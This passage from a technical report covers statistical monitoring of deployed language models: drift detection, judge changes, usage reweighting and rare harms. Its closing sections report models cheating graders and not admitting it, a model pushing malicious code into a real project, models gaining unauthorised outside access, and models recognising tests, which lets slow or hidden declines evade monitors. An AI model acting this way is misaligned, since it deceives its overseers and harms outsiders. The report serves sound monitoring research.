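Their test also divides each prompt's multiplier by exp(ε), where ε is a tolerance for changes too small to matter. They set ε for the translation test by measuring how much Llama 3's scores moved when the prompt included worked examples. A company could choose its own tolerance the same way, using a change it already considers harmless.

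Richter and colleagues had a program that could score every answer. Later work has tried to relax that requirement. Zhou and colleagues' monitors learn what to score, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, deal with the case where correct answers exist for only a few questions. At each step of their trial, the monitor received one question with a correct answer and 15 without. Another model supplied synthetic answers for all 16. The estimated error rate is

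error rate on the 15, judged by the synthetic answers + (true error − synthetic error) on the one with a correct answer.

The term in brackets corrects the synthetic answers' bias on average, however poor those answers are. If they are good, the estimate also varies less than an estimate based on the single correct answer. If they prove unreliable, the method can give them less weight in both terms.

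The monitored model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from several standard benchmarks. The questions became harder from step 200 while the model stayed the same, which this report calls usage drift. The combined method raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the correct answers. When GPT-4.1 supplied the synthetic answers, the alarm came at step 450. The share of unchanged runs with a false alarm stayed below the 15% target throughout.

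The saving is modest. Much of the delay arises because the method monitors the average error since deployment. In the trial, that average first exceeded the permitted level at step 280, 80 steps after the questions changed. If the change had come after 2,000 steps of ordinary questions, the average would have taken another 800 steps to exceed that level. Monitoring the average suits a user who wants to know whether total harm has passed a limit. A CUSUM resets during good periods, so it is better for detecting that a model has recently got worse.

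### Changes behind real APIs

In these trials the researchers made the changes themselves and knew when they happened. Researchers who study commercial APIs look for changes the provider may have made, and they usually don't know whether there were any.

The log-probability study by Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of hourly monitoring, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in models with public weights, where users might expect the most stability. For each endpoint, the method compared the latest 24 hourly responses with the previous 24. It flagged a change if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A change therefore takes up to a day to show fully, and a slow drift may never be flagged because both sets of responses shift together.

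Nobody knows how many of the 37 were false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers, but xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes daily checks on 53 endpoints over 23 days. Each check used five prompts for which two or more first words of the answer were almost equally likely. A change counted only if the answers had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more, so detection took at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition. One of these changes is confirmed, because the provider, Together AI, had stated in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Eight changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days correspond to about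 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, though the sample is small and favoured cheap endpoints.

Both studies also tested their methods on open models modified by known amounts. The method based on nearly tied words had an AUC of 0.87 even for models fine-tuned on a single example, where AUC now means the chance that the test gives a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one. In the field study, hourly monitoring would have cost an average of 52 cents a year per endpoint. By contrast, Chauvin and colleagues report that DailyBench, which ran a broad benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

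The company could use such a probe to shorten its detection delay. The probe would detect many changes within days, but it wouldn't show whether the pass rate had fallen. When it raised an alarm, the company could run its 200 prompts ten times at once instead of waiting ten days. If the answers are independent, 2,000 of them are enough to make a three-point fall fairly clear. The company would still need the ordinary CUSUM for changes that don't affect the first word of an answer.

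### Systems that are supposed to change

All these methods assume that a system without a fault behaves consistently. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a system whose behavior changes even without a fault. They simulated five agents that learned by asking one another questions. Each agent used GPT-4o mini and had its own memory. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and 10 had answers that changed over time. At each step, they reduced all the agents' responses to a single number, and a control chart raised an alarm if that number fell outside limits based on earlier steps.

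With limits fixed after step 300, the chart gave repeated false alarms as the agents kept learning. Limits based on the latest 200 steps mostly avoided this. Helm and colleagues then turned one agent hostile from step 400, so that it eventually answered 75% of questions with a planted phrase. The chart clearly detected the change when it took 10 steps. When the change took 800 steps, the limits moved with the agents' behaviour and the chart mostly gave no alarm, although the other agents' accuracy ended lower than after the fast attack.

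The experiment was repeated 100 times for each condition, with a simple function in place of the language model to save money. With limits five standard deviations wide, the slow attack was nearly indistinguishable from no attack.

A CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness, as in the earlier example, where a pass rate declined slowly without raising an alarm. Helm and colleagues still suggest running a CUSUM alongside their own chart, because one may catch a schedule that the other misses.

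They conjecture that no monitor can both accept legitimate learning and detect every hostile change. They prove the weakness only for moving baselines, and the proof assumes, among other things, that scores are independent, which is not true in their own simulations. The conjecture seems less discouraging if the monitor has some correct answers to check against. In their simulation, agents should keep answering the 40 fixed questions correctly however much they learn about the other 10. A separate chart of accuracy on those 40, with a baseline that never moves, would not flag that learning as a fault, and it could detect a slow attack that made answers to those questions worse.

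### The trial that is still missing

A search of preprints found no trial of the 2007 distribution-free chart on language-model scores. Chauvin and colleagues mention CUSUM charts as an alternative to explore. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI (2026)* proposes a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge, adjusted for the risk of each case, but does not test it.

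The closest use on language-model output is in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset (2026)*, which applies a learned CUSUM within a single answer to detect the token (a word or word fragment) at which the model starts making things up. It measures ARL0 in faithful tokens, with 100 as a typical target. Monitoring a deployed model for eighteen months is a different problem, in which slow servers and an estimated baseline matter much more.

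A useful trial would have to measure false alarms as well as delay. In a simulation for *Who Drifted (2026)*, repeating an ordinary significance test at every step gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams, and some apparent detections came before the change. The API studies have enough data for this, because 42.8 endpoint-years with one score a day should produce about 28 false alarms at an ARL0 of 550 days. But nobody could tell those from real detections without knowing when providers made changes.

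Researchers could avoid that problem by running an open model on their own servers and replacing it with a slightly modified version on a known date. Using real traffic would make the correlation between scores realistic. Ten separate streams with daily scores would take about eighteen months to produce ten false alarms. Hourly scores would take about three weeks, but they would probably be more strongly correlated, so the researchers would have to estimate Ω² again.

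## Was it the model, the users or the judge that changed?

Suppose the company's chart raises an alarm, and the pass rate really has fallen from 80% to 77%. The alarm is evidence that the average score has moved, but it does not identify the cause. The model may have got worse, users may have begun to ask harder questions, or the judge may have become stricter. The company might change providers if the model has got worse, but a stricter judge would lower the pass rate even if the answers were as good as before.

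Different score streams respond to different causes:

| What changed | Probe set | Live traffic | Old answers, scored again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Moves | Moves | Stays the same |
| The users | Stays the same | Moves | Stays the same |
| The judge | Moves | Moves | Moves |

A probe set excludes usage drift but covers only its own prompts, so monitoring answers to what people really ask requires live traffic. If the judge repeatedly scores the same stored answers, the scores can change only if the judge does. In the table, "the model" includes the other parts of a deployed system that Xie lists, such as its document collection, tools and refusal policy.

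### When only the requests change

Suppose the company scores 200 live requests a day, some easy and some hard. The model passes 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, before and after the alarm. Only the mix changes:

| | Reference period | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of easy requests | 75% | 67.5% |
| Share of hard requests | 25% | 32.5% |
| Overall pass rate | 80% | 77% |

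To check whether the model has changed, the company can apply the old shares to the new pass rates:

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%.

This is the same as counting each new easy answer 1.11 times (0.75/0.675) and each hard one 0.77 times (0.25/0.325). The three-point fall disappears, so the change in the mix explains all of it.

In this example, the reweighted daily rate has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, slightly less than the raw rate's 2.8, because random variation in the mix no longer affects it. Its ten-day average has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so an average near 80% would be good evidence against a three-point fall in the model's performance. The company could also run its CUSUM on the reweighted rate from the start.

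The method works only if the categories capture what makes requests difficult. If the requests in the hard category became harder, the reweighted rate would fall even if the model hadn't changed. A new kind of request has no old pass rate for comparison, so the company has to report it separately.

The model must not influence the categories either. In OpenAI's Codex investigation, sessions with more compactions had worse results. Reweighting by the number of compactions could hide part of a real decline, because a worse model may need more attempts to finish a task, which makes sessions longer and causes more compactions. It is safer to classify each request by what the user wrote before the model first replied.

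Users now get a correct answer 77% of the time, even if the model is unchanged. The reweighted rate is the right number to use in a complaint to the provider, and the raw rate for deciding whether the service is still good enough.

### Reweighting without fixed categories

Real requests rarely fall into two neat groups. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, extend conformal test martingales, the rank-based bets described earlier, to inputs whose mix changes gradually. Ordinary conformal p-values count every reference example equally. Their version gives each one a weight proportional to

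(how common such inputs are now) / (how common they were in the reference period).

In the example above, the weights would be 32.5/25 = 1.3 for hard requests and 67.5/75 = 0.9 for easy ones. These weights adjust the reference data to the new mix, whereas the company adjusted the new data to the old mix. A classifier estimates the weights by learning to tell recent inputs from reference inputs, so nobody has to define categories.

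The method runs two detectors side by side. One sees only the inputs, and when it finds a shift, the other starts using the weights. Together they give a rough diagnosis:

| Input detector | Weighted detector | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | No alarm | The inputs changed mildly, and the weights correct for it |
| Shift | Alarm | The inputs changed too much for the weights to correct |
| No shift | Alarm | The relation between inputs and correct outputs changed |

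If users and model change at the same time, both detectors respond, and the table blames the inputs alone.

Using data from a US survey of medical spending, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after 500 observations. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though the predictions stayed as reliable as before, while the weighted martingale did not. On photographs, the weighted martingale did not raise an alarm when the images were slightly or moderately brightened, but it did when most of them were severely altered.

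They also changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three datasets. With a 1% cap on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the weighted detector took an average of 116 to 190 observations to detect the change, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks the error rate directly. With an ARL0 of 20,000, the advantage mostly disappeared. The weighted detector averaged 102, 156 and 143 observations on the three datasets, compared with 111, 154 and 193 for the best alternative.

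While using Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, Prinster and colleagues found that their original theorem was false and narrowed the guarantee by adding a condition. Each new observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. A slow server would break this condition if it made today's observations resemble yesterday's more than last month's. The guarantee also assumes that the estimated weights are right, so an alarm can mean only that the classifier estimated them badly. The experiments used small neural networks with known correct outputs, and Prinster and colleagues leave language models and agents to future work.

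A shift that this method treats as harmless can still leave users worse off. In the company's example, the weights would adjust for the increase in hard requests, but the average error, which Zhang and colleagues monitor, would still rise.

### How judges change

A judge can change without notice, just as the system it scores can. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that a Gemini judge changed its labels between scoring rounds although the researchers had changed nothing. They found this by rescoring 150 old answers a day later. A second judge, Claude, repeated 95.3% of its main decisions on the same answers. The researchers then pinned the Gemini client to one version, turned off automatic updates and rescored the affected comparisons in a single day.

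Newer judges are not reliably stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change:

- **Origin:** all scores move up or down together. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations.
- **Order:** some proposals overtake others. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones.
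- **Resolution:** the judge stops telling good from bad. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each.

A change of origin requires recalibration, and a change of order requires scoring the old items again. If resolution has collapsed, the new judge should not be used. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls on a fixed set of items, called anchors, to find out which case applies.

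Anchors are better for detecting a change than for measuring it. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor on 48 anchors, but only 0.11 stricter on a larger pool, where the difference could have been chance. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the anchors understated the change. The new judge was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on the pool. The two versions placed 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the pool's proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off. Recalibrating with the anchors reduced disagreement on the pool to 19%, which is still far too much for a company trying to detect a three-point fall.

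### Telling a worse product from a changed judge

Yitao Li's *Who Drifted*, written in June 2026, turns anchors into a continuous monitor. Before monitoring starts, Li sets aside 200 items that people have already scored. During monitoring, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor after every fifth ordinary item. The monitor records the gap

judge's score − human score

and compares its average with the average at the start. The items and human scores never change, so a worse product can't affect the gap.

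The monitor runs two sets of bets in parallel, one that the product's scores have fallen and the other that the gap on the anchors has moved in either direction. If the judge becomes stricter, both will eventually raise an alarm, and the product alarm may come first. Li therefore adds a guard window of W items. After a product alarm, the monitor waits up to W items for an anchor alarm. If one comes by then, or came before the product alarm, the verdict is "judge". Otherwise it is "system", meaning the product.

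If only the product changes, the chance of a "judge" verdict is at most 10%, however long the window. A longer window makes a change in the judge less likely to produce a "system" verdict, but it delays every "system" verdict.

Li tested the monitor on assistant answers and on summaries, with 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each condition. Any change came at item 300. In one condition a newer version, Gemini 3.5 Flash, replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another the judge stayed the same but got a stricter prompt. With a window of 300 items, the results were:

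| What changed | Correct verdict | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's version | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Judge's prompt, with or without a worse product | Judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Product only | System | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | None | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The perfect score for the version change is limited evidence of accuracy, because this change could never have produced a false "system" verdict. The new judge was slightly more lenient, and the product monitor responds only to falling scores. The anchors did detect a small shift, of at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the median delay was about 500 items.

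The stricter prompt is the real test of attribution, because it lowered most scores. With a window of 50 items, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of the 120 runs on assistant answers. With 300 items, it did so in 10. However, the product had also got worse in half of those 120 runs, and Li counts "judge" as correct there too. A company that stopped investigating when the monitor reported "judge" would miss a real decline in the product.

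Too few anchors can make most of the verdicts wrong. In a simulation with a large artificial shift in the judge, 50 anchors and one anchor call per 20 items, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on assistant answers and 58 of 60 on summaries. The product alarm went off long before there was enough evidence from the anchors to detect the shift in the judge.

Li also ran two conventional detectors on the same anchor scores. The first was the repeated significance test mentioned earlier, a rolling z-test, which gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams of assistant answers and 67% of unchanged streams of summaries. The second was Page–Hinkley, a relative of the CUSUM, with a threshold calibrated on unchanged streams. It kept false alarms to 8% and 3%, but caught the version change only 8% of the time on assistant answers and 40% on summaries. An allowance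 set for larger shifts could also explain these misses, so they don't rule out a better-tuned CUSUM.

The monitor may also miss a judge that changes only on coding questions, because the anchors are pooled across topics. Human scores can go out of date as standards change. Li's proof treats the judge's first scores as an exact baseline, which is right only if an unchanged judge always gives an anchor the same score. If scores vary between calls with a standard deviation of 0.1, one pass over 200 anchors leaves an error of about 0.007 in the baseline, a tenth of the largest shift in the version change. Scoring every anchor several times at the start would reduce this error. The full monitor costs about 64% as much as having the main judge score every item.

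A company without human scores can still detect a change in its judge. The human scores cancel out when it calculates the change in the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones, leaving only the change in the judge's scores. The company can therefore store the judge's original scores and use them in place of the human ones. It needs people only to decide which version of the judge is right.

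### When people respond to the model

A change in the model can also change how people use it, so these causes are not always separate. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people using the older DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, they got 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts for the better model.

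A fixed probe set would have measured only the first half. After an update, live scores may keep moving for weeks as people learn which prompts work, even though the model changed on a single day. Scores on the probe set can also fall while users do fine, if the new version handles the old wording badly and people quickly find better wording.

A model can also appear to get worse because staff act on its output. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as likely to be readmitted within 30 days, and 40 of them would be without extra care. Doctors arrange early follow-up appointments, which prevent half of those readmissions. Only 20 of the 100 return, so the share of correct warnings falls from 40% to 20% although the predictions are as good as before. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls such a feedback loop self-negating.

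Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated CUSUM charts for this hospital example. A chart that ignored the doctors' response was the fastest to raise an alarm when risks rose for all patients, partly because the follow-up appointments had already lowered the share of correct warnings. In some other cases, it was among the slowest.

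One remedy is to give more weight to the outcomes of patients who were unlikely to receive the treatment they got. If only one high-risk patient in ten goes without a follow-up, that patient counts for ten. The hospital can estimate the probability of each treatment from past decisions, or set it by assigning some follow-ups at random. The more closely doctors follow the model, the larger and less reliable the weights become. In the simulations, an unweighted chart detected changes most consistently. It compared each patient's outcome with the risk the model had predicted for the treatment that patient received.

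Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, examined the simpler approach of monitoring only untreated patients. They showed that it works if recorded information explains who gets treated, or if the bias from unrecorded reasons for treatment stays constant. But when doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the model had got worse mainly for high-risk patients, detection took much longer because few of the affected patients were left to monitor.

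A company may not know whether such feedback exists. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes testing for it by experiment and repeating the test periodically, because the answer can change. For example, the company could hide the model's suggestion from staff in a few randomly chosen low-risk cases and compare the outcomes.

### Checks after an alarm

The company should base its checks on new data wherever it can. A chart raises an alarm after a run of bad scores, so the pass rate in the days just before an alarm tends to be lower than the model's true pass rate, even when nothing has changed.

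**Rescoring old answers** is the cheapest check, because it needs no new answers from the model. Suppose the judge normally reverses about 5% of its decisions, much as Claude did in *QuantiBias*. If the company rescores 2,000 answers from the reference period, chance reversals in the two directions should nearly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of about half a point in the pass rate. A three-point fall would then clearly come from the judge. With only 200 answers, the standard deviation would be 1.6 points, too large to tell whether the same fall came from the judge or from chance. The sample should be random, because if the company rescored only failed answers, some would pass by chance and the judge would appear to have become more lenient.

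If the judge still gives the old answers the same scores, the company can repeat the side-by-side comparison described for announced updates, sending its stored prompts on the same day to the current model and to an older version pinned by date. With 2,000 independent answers from each, the difference in pass rates has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a three-point gap would be fairly clear. Doubling the number of answers would reduce the standard error to 0.9 points.

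A pinned version is an imperfect control because the provider may change the servers while keeping the weights fixed, and a server fault can affect both versions equally. The test must also go through the product that people use, as the Claude Code faults showed. If the system looks up documents, the company should also save those and run the prompts once with the saved documents and once with the current ones.

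Stored live prompts can also separate users from model, in the way that Jahani and colleagues separated them. For example:

| Prompts | Model version | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| From before the change | Pinned | 80% |
| From before the change | Current | 80% |
| From after the change | Current | 77% |

Here the users' requests account for the whole fall. If the second row were also 77%, the model would account for it instead. The comparison is harder for long conversations, because a user's second message responds to the model's first answer, and a different version would have answered differently. The company can compare first answers only, or replay each conversation up to a fixed point and score the next reply.

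The company can compare pass rates by region, language, app version and type of request. A fault on a few servers may barely move the average but badly affect the people whose requests go there, as with Anthropic's sticky routing. If the company tests 20 groups at the 5% level, however, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look bad when nothing is wrong. It should use the days around the alarm to choose a suspicious group, then test that group on requests from the following days.

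## Which changes would leave the average unmoved?

All of these checks start with an alarm, but a chart of the average pass rate may raise none, or raise one months late, even when some answers have become much worse. An updating baseline can absorb a slow decline, as in the earlier rolling-average example, but other changes can go undetected even with a fixed baseline.

### Gains that offset losses

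Suppose the company's probe set has 100 coding questions and 100 medical ones, and the model passes 80% of each. An update raises coding to 85% and lowers medicine to 75%. The average is still 80%, so no choice of K and H will help the chart detect the change.

Real updates have moved scores in opposite directions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On questions asking whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A company that split such questions equally between the two models would have seen its average accuracy fall only from 66.8% to 63.7%.

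A separate chart for each subject would solve this problem. The two charts together would give one false alarm per 550 days if each had an ARL0 of about 1,100 days. With k = 0.1, the medical chart would detect the five-point fall after about 14 days, two or three days later than if it were the only chart. The company could instead give medical answers more weight in a single average, but then some other combination of changes would cancel out. If medical answers counted three times as much, a 15-point gain in coding would cancel a five-point loss in medicine.

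Changes can also offset each other between prompts on the same subject. Chen and colleagues asked the models to count "happy numbers", which are defined by a rule about the squares of their digits. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.2%, but 77.2% of its final answers changed. A company with a fixed probe set can count how many prompts get a verdict that differs from their usual one. If 20 of the 200 normally do, and an update makes ten more fail and ten more pass, the count doubles while the pass rate stays the same. A chart of the count would detect this in about three days if the verdicts are independent.

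### A failure in a small group

If the pass rate falls from 80% to 50% on 2% of the prompts, the average falls by 0.6 points, or about 0.21σ. With k = 0.1, the sum climbs by 0.11σ a day, and an alarm takes about 80 days. With k = 0.53, the allowance is larger than the fall, and an alarm takes about 135 days.

In a set of 200 prompts, the affected group has only four. The company could still detect the failure much sooner by looking at those four separately or by sending more prompts like them. These are rough figures for k = 0.1 and an overall ARL0 of 550 days:

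| What the company monitors | Days until an alarm |
|---|---|
| Average of all 200 prompts | 80 |
| 50 groups of four prompts, each with its own chart | 22 |
| The average, plus one chart for this group | 11 |
| The average, plus one chart for this group with 50 prompts a day | 3 |

The methods in the last two rows require the company to know in advance which group to watch, and the last one also requires 46 extra answers a day. With 50 charts, each needs an ARL0 of 27,500 days. Four answers a day are too few for the threshold formula to be accurate.

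Li's *Who Drifted* tested a monitor on streams with a mild decline confined to one topic. The monitor uses a cheap judge on every item and an expensive one on a sample. When it pooled all topics, it never detected the decline, whether the expensive judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the items. With separate bets for each topic, it detected the decline at the same rates of sampling.

The separate bets need more evidence to raise an alarm. Li's alarm limit is the number of criteria times the number of topics, divided by the permitted chance of a false alarm. With five criteria and a 10% chance, going from one pooled topic to ten separate ones raises the limit from 50 to 500. Because a winning bet grows exponentially, it needs only about 60% more time to reach the higher limit if it gets as many scored items as before.

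No chart can detect a fault if the probe set contains no prompts from the affected group. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that 200 randomly chosen prompts include no example of it.

### Harms too rare for a pass rate

If one reply in 10,000 is harmful and the rate doubles, the share of harmless replies falls by 0.01 percentage points. An event-count chart suits this change better than a chart of daily averages. It adds 1 to a running sum for each harmful reply, subtracts 0.000144 for every reply graded, and resets the sum to zero whenever it goes negative. The subtraction is 1.44 per 10,000 replies, between the old rate of 1 and the new rate of 2.

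With a limit of about 11, this chart gives one false alarm per 100 million replies and detects the doubling after a little under 200,000 replies, nearly 40 of them harmful. A provider that graded a million replies a day would detect the doubling within five hours and get a false alarm about every 100 days. The company, with 200 replies a day, would need about two and a half years to detect it. If it accepted a false alarm every 550 days, it would still need about 26,000 replies, or more than four months.

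These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge also flags one harmless reply in 1,000, the doubling raises the number of flags only from about 11 to 12 per 10,000. Detecting it with a false-alarm rate of one per 100 million replies then takes more than a million graded replies. A second, more careful check of everything the judge flags would remove most of this noise with little extra work. Harmful replies may also cluster, because one user can obtain many in a single session, so the company should count affected sessions instead of individual replies.

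A small company can make rare harms appear more often in its monitoring sample by choosing prompts likely to provoke them. Suppose the model gives harmful replies to 1% of these prompts, and the same fault raises this to 2%. At 200 prompts a day and an ARL0 of 550 days, the chart would detect the rise in about six days. This works only if the fault affects those prompts as well as real conversations.

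For the rarest harms, even a provider has to search instead of sampling at random. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. After finding a fourth among transcripts that the scan had missed, it widened the search to about 481 million. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

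A random sample of a million of those transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four. But a targeted search finds only incidents that leave the signs it looks for. The number of incidents it finds can be charted only if the search rule stays the same, because a wider search will find more even when the model hasn't changed.

### More variation around the same average

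A model can also become less consistent without becoming worse on average. Suppose the variance of the daily pass rate doubles while its average stays at 80%. With k = 0.1, the company's chart would give an alarm after about 165 days on average instead of 550, and engineers would look for a drop that hadn't happened. If the variance halved, the average wait for an alarm would be more than twelve years.

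Kim (2015) developed a distribution-free CUSUM chart for variability. It divides the scores into non-overlapping batches, estimates the variance parameter Ω² from them, and runs a CUSUM on the estimates. Using Ω² allows for correlation between scores. A formula gives the control limits, as with the 2007 chart.

Estimating a variance takes more data than estimating an average. With seven independent, normal scores in a batch, the variance estimate has a standard deviation equal to 58% of the true variance. A CUSUM of these weekly estimates, with its own ARL0 of 550 days, would detect a doubled variance in about a month. Running it beside the chart of the average would roughly double the false alarms unless the company raised the limits on both charts.

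Monitoring Ω² could also show the company that its control limit no longer fits. If the lag-one correlation rose from zero to 0.5, the variance of single scores could stay the same, but Ω² would triple and the chart of the average would give far more false alarms. Weekly batches are too short to measure Ω² well, and 20-day batches would give the company only 27 estimates in 550 days.

The company can check scores such as answer length more quickly, because it gets 200 of them each day. It can count how many fall outside the range that normally contains the middle 80%. If lengths follow a bell curve and their standard deviation grows by about a quarter, the share outside that range rises from 20% to 30%. A chart of that share would detect the change in about four days, even if the average length stayed the same.

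*Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes* applies the same idea to the whole distribution. It divides the reference scores into intervals that each contain an equal share, then uses two statistics to compare new scores with these shares. One statistic orders the intervals from lowest to highest and works best for a shift in the average. The other orders them from the centre outwards and works best for a change in spread. The chart uses whichever statistic is larger, and after an alarm it can identify the kind of change.

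A chart that covers more kinds of change is usually less sensitive to each. The paper cites simulations in which an earlier all-purpose chart detected increases in spread well but was worse than competing charts at detecting other changes, including shifts in the average. Zhou and colleagues describe the same trade-off for text and images, which is why they let the monitor learn what to detect.

### Behaviour that nobody scores

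GPT-4's apparent loss of mathematical ability in 2023 led to a dispute about what a score measures. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem*, reported that accuracy fell from 98% to 2%, citing the first version of Chen and colleagues' study. That version asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", whatever the number was. A test with only primes therefore made a change in guessing look like a collapse in ability. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, both versions would have scored about 50%, and a chart of accuracy would not have shown the change.

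Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, which produced the 84.0% and 51.1% above. The March version seems to have been doing more than guessing, because even if it got every prime right, it must have recognised at least 68% of the composites. The results probably conflict because Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every composite with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts. About 95% of composites in the tested range have such a factor, so the March version may have been able to find small factors but not large ones.

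The June version had not necessarily lost the ability. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four because it no longer followed the instruction to think step by step. In March, that instruction had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but in June it made almost no difference. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that behaviour had changed and that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same ability. For a company whose software relied on the old prompts, the damage could be as great as if the ability had been lost. A chart of answer length would have detected the change immediately, but it would also have added another source of false alarms.

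*ChatLog (2023)* repeated questions from 21 benchmarks monthly and daily. Chen and colleagues describe most of the shifts it found as below 5%, far smaller than those they found themselves.

Passes from more recent models are harder to interpret, because the model may have cheated by exploiting a flaw in the task or its environment. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. The models did not reliably admit it when asked. If a model used to solve 80% of the company's problems, and now solves 70% and tricks the grader on another 10%, the pass rate is unchanged. The company would find two or three such cases a day if it checked how the model reached 20 of that day's passing answers, but each check takes much longer than reading a verdict.

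A model's answers to questions can also differ from what it does during a task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident from UK AISI's cybersecurity tests in July, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. The researchers recreated the situation with simulated tools and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although it usually said, when asked directly, that this would harm a real person.

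The model would have given safe answers to a probe set of direct questions. Detecting the behaviour requires a simulated task, which can take up to 200 steps and costs far more than a single answer. But a large change would take only a few runs to detect. In a broader set of simulated tasks, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. At that rate, five runs have a 99% chance of including at least one attempt.

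### When the model recognises the test

The same broader evaluation found much lower rates for newer Claude models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But a far larger share of these models' runs included a suggestion that the task was a test of whether the model would respect limits. Such suggestions appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the cause.

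The effect on a monitor is easy to calculate. If a model recognises a share r of the probes, then

measured rate = (1 − r) × rate in real use + r × rate in recognised tests.

If a model attacked in 60% of the test runs it believed were real and in none of those it recognised as tests, recognising 90% of the runs would reduce its measured rate to 6%. Recognition alone could explain Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% only if the model recognised 99.5% of the runs. Some real improvement is therefore plausible but not proven, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the evaluation was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of this kind, although the question may have prompted some of these.

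The average can also hide a decline when the model recognises tests. Suppose an update raises the rate of harmful replies from 1% to 5% in real use, but leaves it at 1% in tests the model recognises. If the new model recognises 90% of the company's 200 probes, the measured rate rises only to 1.4%. With k = 0.1, an alarm would take nearly four weeks instead of two or three days.

How often models recognize that they are being tested varies between models and tests. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that in about 29% of transcripts, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test. Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model showed signs of this mistake during work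 inside the company.

More realistic tests help. In 2025, UK AISI simulated a coding assistant working inside an AI company, and models considered that they might be in a test much less often than in the standard version of the tool. The company monitoring its model could similarly take its probes from real requests and send them through the same product and kind of account as its users.

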